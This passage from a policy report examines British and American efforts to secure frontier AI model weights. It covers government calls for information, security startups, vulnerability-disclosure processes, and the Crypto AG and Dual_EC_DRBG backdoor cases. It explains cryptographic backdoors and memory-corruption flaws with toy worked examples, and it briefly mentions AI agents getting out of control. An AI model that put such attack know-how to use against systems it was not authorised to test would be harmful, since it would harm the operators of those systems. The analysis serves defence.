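| System-wide monitoring | Give investigators the records they need after a break-in |
| Defence against malicious queries | Stop outsiders from reconstructing a model from its answers |

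The first area could include the bandwidth limits that the SL5 standard relies on, though the call does not mention them. The call also leaves out guards, shielded buildings and staff vetting. These omissions are reasonable for a programme about computing, and the security agencies already know how to do some of this work. But a developer could adopt good products from all eight areas and still lose its weights to an engineer with permission to copy them.

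Respondents had a month to send up to five pages plus annexes. The government told them to leave out classified information and sensitive details, and warned that the Freedom of Information Act might apply to what they sent. AI developers therefore had good reason not to describe their worst weaknesses, which the government most needs to know about. The government also asked respondents whether they were willing to talk further, so it may be able to learn about these weaknesses in private.

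At least two organisations published their responses, both dated 27 February, the day before the deadline. HackerOne, which arranges for outside hackers to look for flaws in its customers' systems, published *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The other response came from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes confidential computing. Both could benefit if the government favoured their methods, as presumably could most companies that responded, so the government will need independent tests to choose between the methods.

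### What has followed

The call offered respondents no funding. The government planned to use the answers to set research priorities and design technical pilots, including structured tests in a controlled environment. These tests could provide evidence of how well a product resists attack, which the evaluations of In-Q-Tel and the British accelerators lacked.

By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published a summary of the responses or announced a pilot or budget tied to the call. Some of the work may be secret, and nine months is not long for a new research programme. DSIT did publish the outcome of its 2024 consultation on the cyber security of AI, which received 123 responses, but that consultation covered a voluntary code of basic precautions for AI systems in general, which is easier to discuss in public than how to stop a foreign intelligence service.

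LASR may also have taken up secure AI infrastructure. It lists a past opportunity called AI Infrastructure Security, with a deadline of 2 March 2026, but gives no companies or results. The dates on that list may be unreliable, because the supply-chain programme has a July deadline there but had finished in April, though the July date could also refer to a second round.

The most relevant new funding is the £18 million for hardware security research that the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced in June. This is more than twice LASR's initial funding, but less than 2 per cent of the plan's £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Its priorities include memory security, where Britain has a technology called CHERI.

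Many break-ins work by making a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it should not touch. With CHERI, each reference to a piece of memory carries a record of where that piece begins and ends, and the processor blocks any access outside those bounds. If a program should send a user 4,000 characters and an attacker tricks it into reading 40,000, the processor stops it at the limit.

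CHERI could prevent some of the software flaws that confidential computing does not address. But the weights of a large model are in the memory of AI chips most of the time, so CHERI in the main processor would protect them only indirectly. It also would not stop a technician who attaches equipment to a server.

In December 2026 the government announced that part of the £18 million would pay for a Secure Hardware Lab. The non-profit lowRISC, which develops open chip designs, will run the lab and help British companies make technology that resists cyber attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). The announcement mentions critical national infrastructure but not model weights.

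In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced much larger sums. AISI will get another £120 million for work including testing AI systems and developing technical standards. Another £60 million will go to a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve Britain's cyber defences. That includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on AI and cyber security. A startup that protects model weights might get some of this fund, but the shield's main purpose is to use AI to defend public services and businesses.

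The government has also made some progress on the danger from AI agents, the last of the four threats in the call. The NCSC and AISI are working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government is also considering how companies should report near misses. This work would help after an agent had got out of control, whereas the call mainly sought ways to prevent this.

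The government's purchases could matter more than its research grants. The hardware plan includes £750 million for a new supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips. The £18 million can pay for prototypes, but a chipmaker has a much stronger reason to add a security feature if a £400 million contract requires it. According to the plan, the government can set expectations for security in the systems it buys. If it asked for chips that verify signed weights and prevent the machine's operator from reading them, AI companies could later buy the same chips.

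### How much of this protects frontier models

| | LASR's startup programmes | The January 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Help British startups develop and sell AI security products | Find ways to protect valuable models and the computers that run them |
| Main users | Infrastructure operators, banks, defence and other organisations that use AI | AI developers, data centres and cloud companies |
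| Money | A share of LASR's £8.2 million, plus support from Cisco | None for respondents |
| Typical attacker | Somebody who exploits weak access controls, careless updates or a model nobody checked | A sophisticated and persistent attacker who adapts to new defences |
| Public results | Nine named companies, but no test results | No summary of responses and no announced pilot |

Only two of LASR's nine named companies, eCora and Secure Agentics, sell something that would directly help protect a frontier developer's weights. LASR's university research might also help. The supply-chain programme did cover model theft, but mainly of small models on devices that a thief could carry away, which are far too small for a frontier model.

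Helping ordinary organisations is still worth doing. A water company that installs a sabotaged model could harm many people, and it has much less security expertise than OpenAI or Google. But counting all of LASR's £8.2 million as spending on frontier AI security would be a mistake.

The call matches frontier developers' needs much better, but so far it has produced questions rather than products. LASR could help by choosing one of the eight research areas as the theme of its next programme and inviting a frontier developer to sponsor the programme alongside Cisco. The developer could describe the problem privately, provide a cluster with dummy weights for testing, and promise to try the best product. Startups working on the hardware would need longer-term funding, from a source such as NSSIF, because that work would take years.

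## RevEng.AI: a state-backed tool for finding software flaws

RevEng.AI, a London company, makes AI models that look for flaws and hidden functions in finished software. GCHQ's accelerator advised it, In-Q-Tel invested in it, and a venture fund owned by NATO governments led its latest investment round. An AI developer could use its product to check the programs that run closest to its model weights, but an intelligence agency could also use it to find a way into those programs.

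### Three state backers

James Patrick-Evans founded RevEng.AI in 2023. It joined NCSC For Startups that September, according to Delancey's *NCSC press release* (2023). Plexal's *NCSC For Startups community crosses half a billion pounds of funding* describes 12 weeks of mentoring and technical advice for a group of five companies.

In June 2025 RevEng.AI issued a press release, *RevEng.ai Secures $4.15M Seed Round to Tackle Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), announcing its first large investment. The investment firm Sands Capital led the round, joined by In-Q-Tel and two venture firms. The company also mentioned continuing work with US federal agencies but did not name them.

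RevEng.AI raised another $15 million in May 2026. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026) led the round, and all four earlier investors invested again. The fund started with about €1 billion from 24 NATO members, including Britain but not the United States. RevEng.AI says demand from businesses and defence organisations is strong, but SiliconANGLE's *RevEng.AI raises $15M to reverse-engineer software binaries and hunt down malicious threats* (2026) notes that the company gives no numbers.

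Three existing private investors invested again, so the company would probably have raised some money without a state fund. But the NATO fund led the round, something Britain's NSSIF rarely does, and the round was more than three times as large as the previous one. The public money may therefore have added more here than in a round that a state fund joins but doesn't lead.

### Reading a program without its source code

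Programmers write source code, in which each function (a small part of the program that does one job) has a readable name. A compiler turns the source code into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor follows. Companies often strip out the names and sell only the machine code, called a binary. Working out what a binary does is called reverse engineering.

A server needs a program called a driver to use its network card. A programmer might write a driver function that copies each incoming message into a space of 2,048 bytes, but forget to check the message's length. An attacker who sends a 3,000-byte message would then overwrite the next 952 bytes of memory. If those bytes determine which instruction the processor runs next, the attacker can make it run something else. Someone reading the source code might see a function called "copy_message" and notice the missing check, but in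 the binary the function is a few dozen unlabelled instructions among millions.

*XFL* (2021), a research paper, shows how software can restore some of the missing labels. Its system predicts several words that describe a function, such as "copy" and "message", then uses a language model to combine them into a name. In tests on 741,724 functions from 10,047 programs, it did significantly better than earlier methods.

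WilBERT, one of RevEng.AI's newest models, looks for similar code in different programs, so an analyst who knows of one flawed function can search for copies of it elsewhere. Ventris, another new model, explains a program and rewrites it as source code that should behave the same way. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *RevEng.AI launches binary analysis models for code* that the models process about 10,000 tokens a second. At that speed, Ventris could write out 50,000 functions of 200 tokens each in about 17 minutes.

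In RevEng.AI's own test, its models recovered source code correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Anthropic's Fable and 45 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The test used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that are much easier than real drivers. If an analyst has to follow an attack through ten functions, and each independently has a 94 per cent chance of being recovered correctly, all ten will be correct only 54 per cent of the time. A better test would be the one that Vals AI, an independent evaluator, built from 262 programs of realistic size and complexity.

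False alarms matter as well. Suppose an AI server runs 50,000 functions, ten of which have a serious flaw. A tool that catches 90 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound functions would report nine real flaws and about 500 false ones. Specialists would have to check every report. If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent, it would produce about five false reports, and one person could check everything in a few days.

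### What an AI developer could check

In 2020 Russian spies added a backdoor to network management software from the American company SolarWinds while its computers were compiling an update. A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing, so the update still had a valid signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The company's stored source code looked clean, so anyone looking for the backdoor had to examine the binary.

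RevEng.AI's product can compare a new software release with an earlier one that the customer trusts. If a driver update is supposed to fix a display problem but contains a new function that opens a network connection, the developer can hold back the update and ask the manufacturer why the function was added.

| Software near the weights | Why a flaw matters | What analysis of the binary could find |
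|---|---|---|
| Drivers for AI chips and network cards | They run with extensive privileges on the server | Missing length checks and unexplained changes between releases |
| Firmware that lets staff manage a server remotely | It can control the machine even when the main system is off | Hidden accounts and built-in passwords |
| The program that passes users' questions to the model | It takes input from strangers and can read the weights | Flaws in how it handles unusual input |
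| The program that decrypts weights in confidential computing | It has the decrypted weights in its memory | Differences from the source code that experts approved |

Drivers are worth checking because often nobody outside the manufacturer has examined them. In *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days*, the blogger ydinkin describes using groups of AI agents to look for bugs in Windows drivers from many companies. Most AI servers run Linux, so these bugs matter little to an AI developer, but manufacturers supply closed software for those servers too.

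Analysing binaries cannot find a flaw in the chip itself. Some manufacturers also encrypt their firmware or forbid customers to reverse-engineer it. A large AI developer could refuse to buy hardware unless the manufacturer lets it inspect the software.

If the developer uploads every program from its most sensitive servers to a supplier's website for analysis, the supplier will have a complete list of what an attacker would need to study. Running the tool on the developer's own isolated machines would be safer.

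### One flaw, several choices

Suppose most leading AI companies, in America and abroad, use the same program to receive users' questions and pass them to the model. Somebody using RevEng.AI's product discovers that a malformed image makes this program run an attacker's code. The attacker could then read the model's weights from memory. Whoever finds the flaw might work for RevEng.AI, an AI developer or an intelligence agency.

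If the finder reports the flaw to the program's maker, the maker might release a fix after 30 days. But the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. A developer that installs the fix the same day is fairly safe, while one that waits two months is in more danger than before the release.

An agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to enter a foreign AI company's servers. The benefit could be considerable, for instance if the agency learned that a hostile government was training a model to attack power grids. But American and British developers' servers would have the same flaw.

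| Choice | Who learns of the flaw | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | The maker first, then everyone | Safer once they install the fix |
| Keep it | The agency and perhaps its allies | Exposed to anyone else who finds it |
| Keep it for three months, then report it | The agency first, then everyone | Exposed for three months longer |
| Quietly warn domestic developers | The agency and trusted staff at those companies | Safer at home, but a leak becomes more likely |

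The danger of keeping a flaw depends on how soon an adversary finds it too. If the chance of that is r in any one year, the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Chance in one year | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |

AI is probably moving many flaws towards the bottom row. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free project that connects ordinary coding agents to professional reverse-engineering tools. More than 200,000 people have bookmarked it on the software site GitHub. An agency that could once expect to be the only one to know about a flaw for years can no longer count on that.

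### EternalBlue

The NSA had a program called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and could take over a computer without the user doing anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only when it feared that somebody had stolen the program. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

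In May 2017 the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A Russian attack called NotPetya used it in June and caused around $10 billion in damage.

Many victims had not installed Microsoft's available fix, so the NSA was not solely at fault. But they had only two months to install it, when they would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw on finding it. The theft also shows that an agency has to guard its attack tools as carefully as an AI developer guards its model weights.

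### How governments decide

In November 2017 the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter, U.S. agencies should disclose newly discovered flaws unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides, and the NSA provides its secretariat. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept undisclosed.

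Britain published its Equities Process a year later, when the NCSC acknowledged that GCHQ keeps some flaws secret. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first. If the panel can't agree, the case goes to a GCHQ board that includes other departments, according to the Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site. A third body, under the NCSC's chief executive, oversees the process. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review a decision to keep a flaw secret within 12 months. That is reasonable if an adversary has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a year, but much too slow if the chance is 50 per cent.

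Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said that Britain's process would "almost certainly" have led to the disclosure of a flaw like the one behind WannaCry. That was an easy claim to make after the damage was known. Still, GCHQ does report serious flaws, including a very powerful one in Microsoft's software. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, considered whether GCHQ had reported that flaw at once, had used it until an opponent captured it, or had caught somebody else using it, and thought any of these would reflect well on GCHQ. The difference matters to Microsoft's customers, because in the second case GCHQ would have knowingly left them exposed.

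The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent watchdog, inspects the British process and has had a legal duty to do so since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. In IPCO's report for 2019, inspectors found careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how well GCHQ assessed the combined risk. This criticism is serious because decisions that could each look sensible can together create a large risk. If an agency keeps 20 flaws, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking or being found by an adversary within a year, the chance that this happens to at least one is 64 per cent.

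AI developers have no vote in either country. SecurityWeek noted that only government agencies take part in the decisions. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, welcomed Britain's openness but objected that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. An official who knows little about AI companies might not realise that an obscure server program protects some of the most valuable files in the country.

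### When a company finds the flaw

The American process applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, and the British one applies to flaws "known to GCHQ", so neither covers a flaw that only RevEng.AI knows about. In-Q-Tel is a private organisation with a minority stake, so its investment does not bring the company's discoveries under either process. Within the limits of its contracts and the law, RevEng.AI can report a flaw, keep it secret or tell a customer.

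| What happens | Does an equities process apply? |
|---|---|
| RevEng.AI tells only the software's maker | No |
| RevEng.AI reports the flaw to the NCSC | No, because the NCSC promises to disclose it |
| RevEng.AI tells an American agency in confidence | Yes, but a confidentiality agreement can restrict disclosure |
| An agency finds the flaw with RevEng.AI's product | Yes |
| One of the two governments passes the flaw to the other | Not in the country that receives it |

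The NCSC's promise, which Townsend quoted in SecurityWeek, gives a company a simple way to make sure a flaw gets fixed. But the company has to trust the NCSC not to share the report with the rest of GCHQ before the fix is ready.

There is no public evidence that RevEng.AI has given an agency a flaw to use in an attack. Its backers describe its purpose as defensive. Dan Bocknek of In-Q-Tel told SecurityBrief UK that the product helps organisations spot hidden functions early and reduce risk. However, the NATO Innovation Fund said in its announcement that the company trained its AI with "elite cyber units inside allied governments". The fund did not say whether those units defend networks or break into them, and many such units do both.

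The US government may also learn of flaws through a new channel it is building. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The president told the NSA and other agencies to help set it up. According to *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the government has not explained how long findings will stay among the participants. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Both an AI developer in the clearinghouse and the NSA's hackers might hear of a flaw weeks before the developer's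 competitors do.

Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the American process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will find. Michael Daniel brings an insider's view as a former White House cybersecurity coordinator. A board that considers flaws one at a time cannot handle thousands a month. The simplest change would be to disclose nearly all flaws automatically and have the board consider only the few that an agency asks to keep secret.

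### Attack tools for defenders

Dreadnode, another company backed by In-Q-Tel, sells attack tools more openly. It builds AI for breaking into computer systems and AI models, so that customers can find their weaknesses before a real attacker does. It raised $14 million from In-Q-Tel, Sands Capital and others, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. In *Dreadnode*, the investor Decibel lists governments and frontier AI developers among the company's customers and argues that good attack tools lead to better defences.

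That argument has considerable merit. Few developers would pay human specialists to make the 60 or so attempts needed for good evidence that a product resists attack, but AI agents could make them in a week. Copies of the same agent tend to overlook the same things, so a developer should use several different systems to make the attempts more independent.

Defenders also have an advantage in using such tools, because they can inspect their own systems freely and fix what they find. Attackers can already use capable AI agents, and could do so even if In-Q-Tel had never invested in RevEng.AI or Dreadnode.

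But finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody repairs them, since an attacker needs just one unrepaired flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which searches important software for flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Some findings may be duplicates or still awaiting a fix, but the gap suggests that checking and repairing flaws takes far longer than finding them.

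The same magazine reports that attackers are known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as for other flaws. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, but it is much weaker evidence about state agencies, which try to avoid detection.

The other objection is that the investors may have mixed motives. In-Q-Tel chooses companies to suit the agencies' "mission objectives", as Steve Bowsher of In-Q-Tel called them in Fortune (2016). A presentation from In-Q-Tel (2026) describes an even closer focus on those missions. The CIA's and NSA's missions include breaking into foreign computers. An agency that wants RevEng.AI to succeed may sincerely want safer software and also hope to find a few flaws that it can keep secret.

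Still, an agency does not need shares to get these abilities, because it can buy the product like any other customer or build its own from free tools. Refusing to deal with a company because In-Q-Tel owns part of it would therefore protect an AI developer very little and deprive it of a useful tool. The developer's security depends much more on who sees the tool's results.

A developer can deal with most of this in the contract. The results of any analysis should belong to the developer and stay on its machines. If the supplier finds a flaw in widely used software, the contract should require it to tell the maker within a week and publish the details after, say, 90 days. The supplier should also have to tell the developer if it reports the flaw to any government first. A government may be able to forbid this by law, so the developer should occasionally check the same software with a tool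 from an unconnected supplier, and investigate if that tool keeps finding serious flaws that the first one missed.

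## Crypto AG and RSA: when intelligence agencies weakened security products

Customers have good historical reasons to ask whom a security company with intelligence links really works for. The strongest are two of RAND's examples of real attacks, which involved the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA very probably put a backdoor in the generator and reportedly paid the security company RSA to make it the default in a widely used product.

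### Crypto AG's secret owners

Boris Hagelin, Crypto AG's founder, supplied cipher machines to American troops in the Second World War. In 1951 he agreed with US intelligence to sell his best models only to countries Washington approved and weaker ones to everyone else. When he needed help switching from mechanical gears to electronics in the 1960s, the NSA provided it and designed the inner workings of the company's first fully electronic machine, released in 1967.

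The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG in June 1970 for about $5.75 million and took half each. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that required no names in the register. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

Most of this comes from *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF. It relies on an internal CIA history from 2004 and a German intelligence history from 2008. Both agencies had reason to exaggerate their success, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later studied the CIA history and had no doubt that it was genuine.

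An electronic cipher machine can generate a long stream of random-looking characters and combine it with the message. Suppose the machine adds each digit of the stream to a digit of the message and keeps only the last digit of the sum. If the message digit is 3 and the stream digit is 8, the machine sends 1. If the stream later repeats, and the same 8 is added to a message digit of 7, the machine sends 5. An eavesdropper who subtracts 1 from 5 gets 4, which is also the difference between 7 and 3, because the stream digit cancels out. With enough such differences, a codebreaker can work out the messages.

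An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to exploit the pattern. According to Miller, the rigged designs sometimes reduced months of codebreaking to seconds. Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest.

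More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment. Its biggest customers in 1981 were Saudi Arabia, Iran and Italy. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they suspected the company's Western ties. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American spies could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic.

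The owners wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that they could pass off as mistakes if anyone found them. Some of the company's engineers noticed the weaknesses anyway. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. By the time managers discovered this, the factory had put the algorithm into 50 machines. The managers sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

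Customers found it much harder to be sure. Argentina suspected its machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982, but Crypto AG's scientific adviser, who secretly worked with the agencies, blamed an outdated device of another type, and Argentina kept buying. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and Crypto Museum, a Dutch online collection of cipher machines, dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

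### What Switzerland knew

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 that Crypto AG belonged to foreign agencies and exported weak machines. This is the main finding of *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The service collected technical details so that it could read the machines' messages too, and later did so with American consent. When the federal police investigated the company in the mid-1990s, the service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company.

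The committee considered the cooperation with the Americans legal, but held that it made Switzerland partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It also thought the service was wrong to keep successive defence ministers uninformed.

The inquiry's most useful finding for an AI developer is that every check indicated Crypto AG had never delivered weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the devices and even influence their design. The committee pointed out that a state needs the same skills to check encryption as to break it. Few AI companies employ people with those skills.

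The committee concluded that Switzerland should buy encryption only from Swiss-owned companies that develop and make it in Switzerland. Its evidence shows that this is not enough, because another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the government and two large firms. The advice would help an American AI developer even less. The developer can easily buy American products, but the NSA is the agency best placed to influence the companies that make them.

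The governments that had used the machines said very little after the press revealed the operation. Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have been an admission of negligence. An AI company that had used a rigged product to protect its model weights would have a similar reason to keep quiet, so other customers might never learn that the product was rigged.

### Two constants and a hidden number

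Encryption keys must be unpredictable. A computer usually collects a little true randomness, then uses a generator to stretch that into as many random numbers as it needs. Dual_EC_DRBG does this with two published constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object with its own form of addition, but ordinary numbers are enough to show the trick.

Let P be 27 and Q be 2, and after every calculation keep only the remainder from dividing by 101. The generator has a secret number called its state. It raises Q to the power of the state to get an output, and P to the power of the state to get the next state. If the state is 10, then

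output: 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 14

next state: 27¹⁰, which leaves 6.

Somebody who sees the output 14 should not be able to work out that the next state is 6. But whoever chose the constants may know that they are related by a hidden number, 7, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 27. That person raises the output to the power of 7:

14⁷ = 105,413,504, which leaves 6.

This is the next state, so the next output will be 2⁶, or 64, and all later outputs are just as easy to predict. The method works for any state s because (Q^s)⁷ equals (Q⁷)^s, which is P^s.

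Anyone could find the 7 by trying a few numbers, but in the smallest standard version of the real generator the hidden number can have 78 digits. That generator also leaves out 16 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows the hidden number has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe in *Dual EC* (2015) how they and other researchers tested the attack on software that secures web connections. A web server sends some of its random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys. The researchers did not know the real hidden number, so they replaced the constants with a pair whose relation they knew. Using 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state in less than three seconds for one version of RSA's BSAFE software and in about an hour for another.

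The same flaw could expose model weights in a rented data centre. If the key server used in confidential computing relied on Dual_EC_DRBG, an eavesdropper who knew the hidden number could use the random number that the server sends unencrypted to predict later ones. The eavesdropper could then probably recover the decryption key for the weights.

### The standard and the $10 million

NIST approved the generator in 2006, although academic cryptographers had already shown that its outputs were not random enough. The NSA had supplied the generator's constants. In 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where one of the constants, Q, came from. Johnson answered that choosing Q another way would have made the hidden number much harder to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and did not let him discuss it publicly.

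Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone knew the hidden number. Users could choose their own constants, but NIST advised against this and would not certify products that used them.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm that the agency had planted the weakness. Nobody has published the hidden number, so outsiders cannot prove that the NSA kept it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said that the agency only wanted to use the generator itself and was happy for others to pick different constants. But the NSA had stopped Johnson from discussing a safer choice, which George's account does not explain.

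*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) then reported, citing two people familiar with the contract, that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in BSAFE. That was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

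RSA denied that it had knowingly agreed to use a flawed generator or had ever signed a contract intending to weaken its products. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA was a trusted partner, and had relied on NIST's judgement after the warning in 2007. It did not say whether the NSA had paid it. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, thought RSA probably had not known about the flaw at first. But it pointed out that NIST's approval explained only why RSA had kept the generator as an option, not why it was still the default after 2007.

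NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013. Customers who waited for this official advice had used a suspect generator for six years after the public warning. NIST (2014) announced the generator's removal from the draft of the revised standard, and the final version followed in 2015.

### Secret control and open investment

The table compares the two cases with a typical In-Q-Tel investment.

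| | Crypto AG | RSA | In-Q-Tel investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The CIA and BND owned the whole company | The NSA owned nothing | A small stake |
| Control | The agencies chose the algorithms | A contract reportedly set the default generator | An observer without a vote, and often a development contract |
| Disclosure | Secret until 2020 | Secret contract, published algorithm | Usually announced, but some holdings are secret |
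| Inspection by customers | Possible only for a few governments | The design was public but the hidden number was not | Depends on the supplier |

Crypto AG is a poor comparison for a startup in which In-Q-Tel or NSSIF has openly bought a few per cent of the shares. A minority shareholder cannot replace the company's algorithms or stop its engineers from fixing them. The founders and private investors would also lose a great deal if customers found out that the product had been deliberately weakened.

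RSA is a more worrying precedent because the NSA apparently needed only a contract and a reputation for expertise, not shares. In-Q-Tel's development agreements also pay companies to change their products for intelligence agencies, and they can matter more to a startup than $10 million did to RSA. For a company with annual sales of $2 million, a $1.5 million agreement would equal three quarters of its sales.

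There is no public evidence that In-Q-Tel has used such an agreement to weaken a product, and most of the work is probably what it appears to be. Refusing suppliers with state shareholders would not have protected anyone from Dual_EC_DRBG. A customer would do better to ask who designed the cryptographic parts of a product and which changes an agency requested. Even honest answers might not reveal a weakness, since RSA's staff may not have known about the one in their product.

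### Which customers should worry

The NSA has a strong interest in keeping American model weights away from foreign spies, so it would take a large risk by weakening a product that American AI developers use, because somebody else might take over the backdoor. That happened to Juniper, an American maker of network equipment whose firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with the company's own constant. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the constant in 2012, which let anyone who knew the new hidden number decrypt customers' traffic.

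An allied government has more reason to worry. The CIA used Crypto AG against Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members by the 1980s. If the Italian government wanted to protect a model trained in Italy, it could not assume an American product was safe because American developers were happy with it, since the supplier might ship a different version abroad, as Crypto AG did.

Governments have recently rejected security products over their makers' nationality, without publishing proof of a backdoor. In February 2025 Australia ordered its departments to remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, citing the risk of espionage and sabotage. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chips, after American politicians proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. In January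 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

These decisions are weak evidence about the products, because China also wants to replace American technology with its own. They do show that a security company can lose a whole country's business because of its nationality, even if no agency owns shares in it. There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a buyer rejecting a product because In-Q-Tel or NSSIF had invested in its maker.

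### What a buyer can check

Publishing the design helps a lot, because Shumow and Ferguson could not have described the backdoor in a secret algorithm. But customers also have to act on what researchers find, and the designer has to explain every constant. A good explanation is a simple public rule that leaves the designer no choice in the value.

An agency can rig a standard even if it publishes the rule used to choose the standard's parameters. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses this problem for elliptic curves. Suppose an agency secretly knows how to break one curve in a million. If it can come up with three million reasonable-sounding rules, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that produces a curve it can break. It can then publish that rule without mentioning the others.

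Independent tests can miss deliberate weaknesses. Statistical tests would not have exposed Crypto AG's machines, because the owners designed the weaknesses to pass them. Certification may also miss faults. Bernstein and colleagues report that one certified version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever it was set to use Dual_EC_DRBG. An AI developer should hire cryptographers who can read the source code and design documents, and who do not depend on the supplier or its government for work.

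The developer then needs to know that the program it receives matches the code those experts read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so several parties can compile it separately and compare the files' hashes. The Italian government could also compare its copy with one delivered to a customer in Washington. This is an easy way to catch a supplier that secretly makes two versions, or an intruder who tampers with an update. It would not have caught the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, because that weakness was in the published design, which every customer received.

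A formal proof has a similar gap. Engineers could have proved that a program implemented Dual_EC_DRBG exactly as NIST specified it, and the backdoor would still have worked. A proof that outsiders cannot predict the outputs would have been more useful, because it would have required the assumption that nobody knew the relation between the points P and Q, which would have prompted a careful reader to ask who chose them.

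Using products from several makers protects a developer even if experts miss the flaw, but only if a thief has to get through every product. Suppose two encryption products each have a 5 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, independently of each other. If the developer encrypts its weights with one and then encrypts the result with the other, using separate keys, a thief needs a backdoor in both, and the chance of that is 0.25 per cent. If the developer instead keeps copies of the weights in two data centres and uses a different product in each, a thief needs a backdoor in only one, and the chance rises to almost 10 per cent.

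Independence is hard to arrange because competing companies' products can contain the same random-number generator. Dozens of encryption libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG, for example. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on links between buildings. A developer should also check that the devices do not share a generator, or supply each device with a mixture of numbers from two unrelated generators. If the developer mixes the numbers properly, an attacker who can predict one generator's output still cannot predict the result.

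## Direct government work with AI companies

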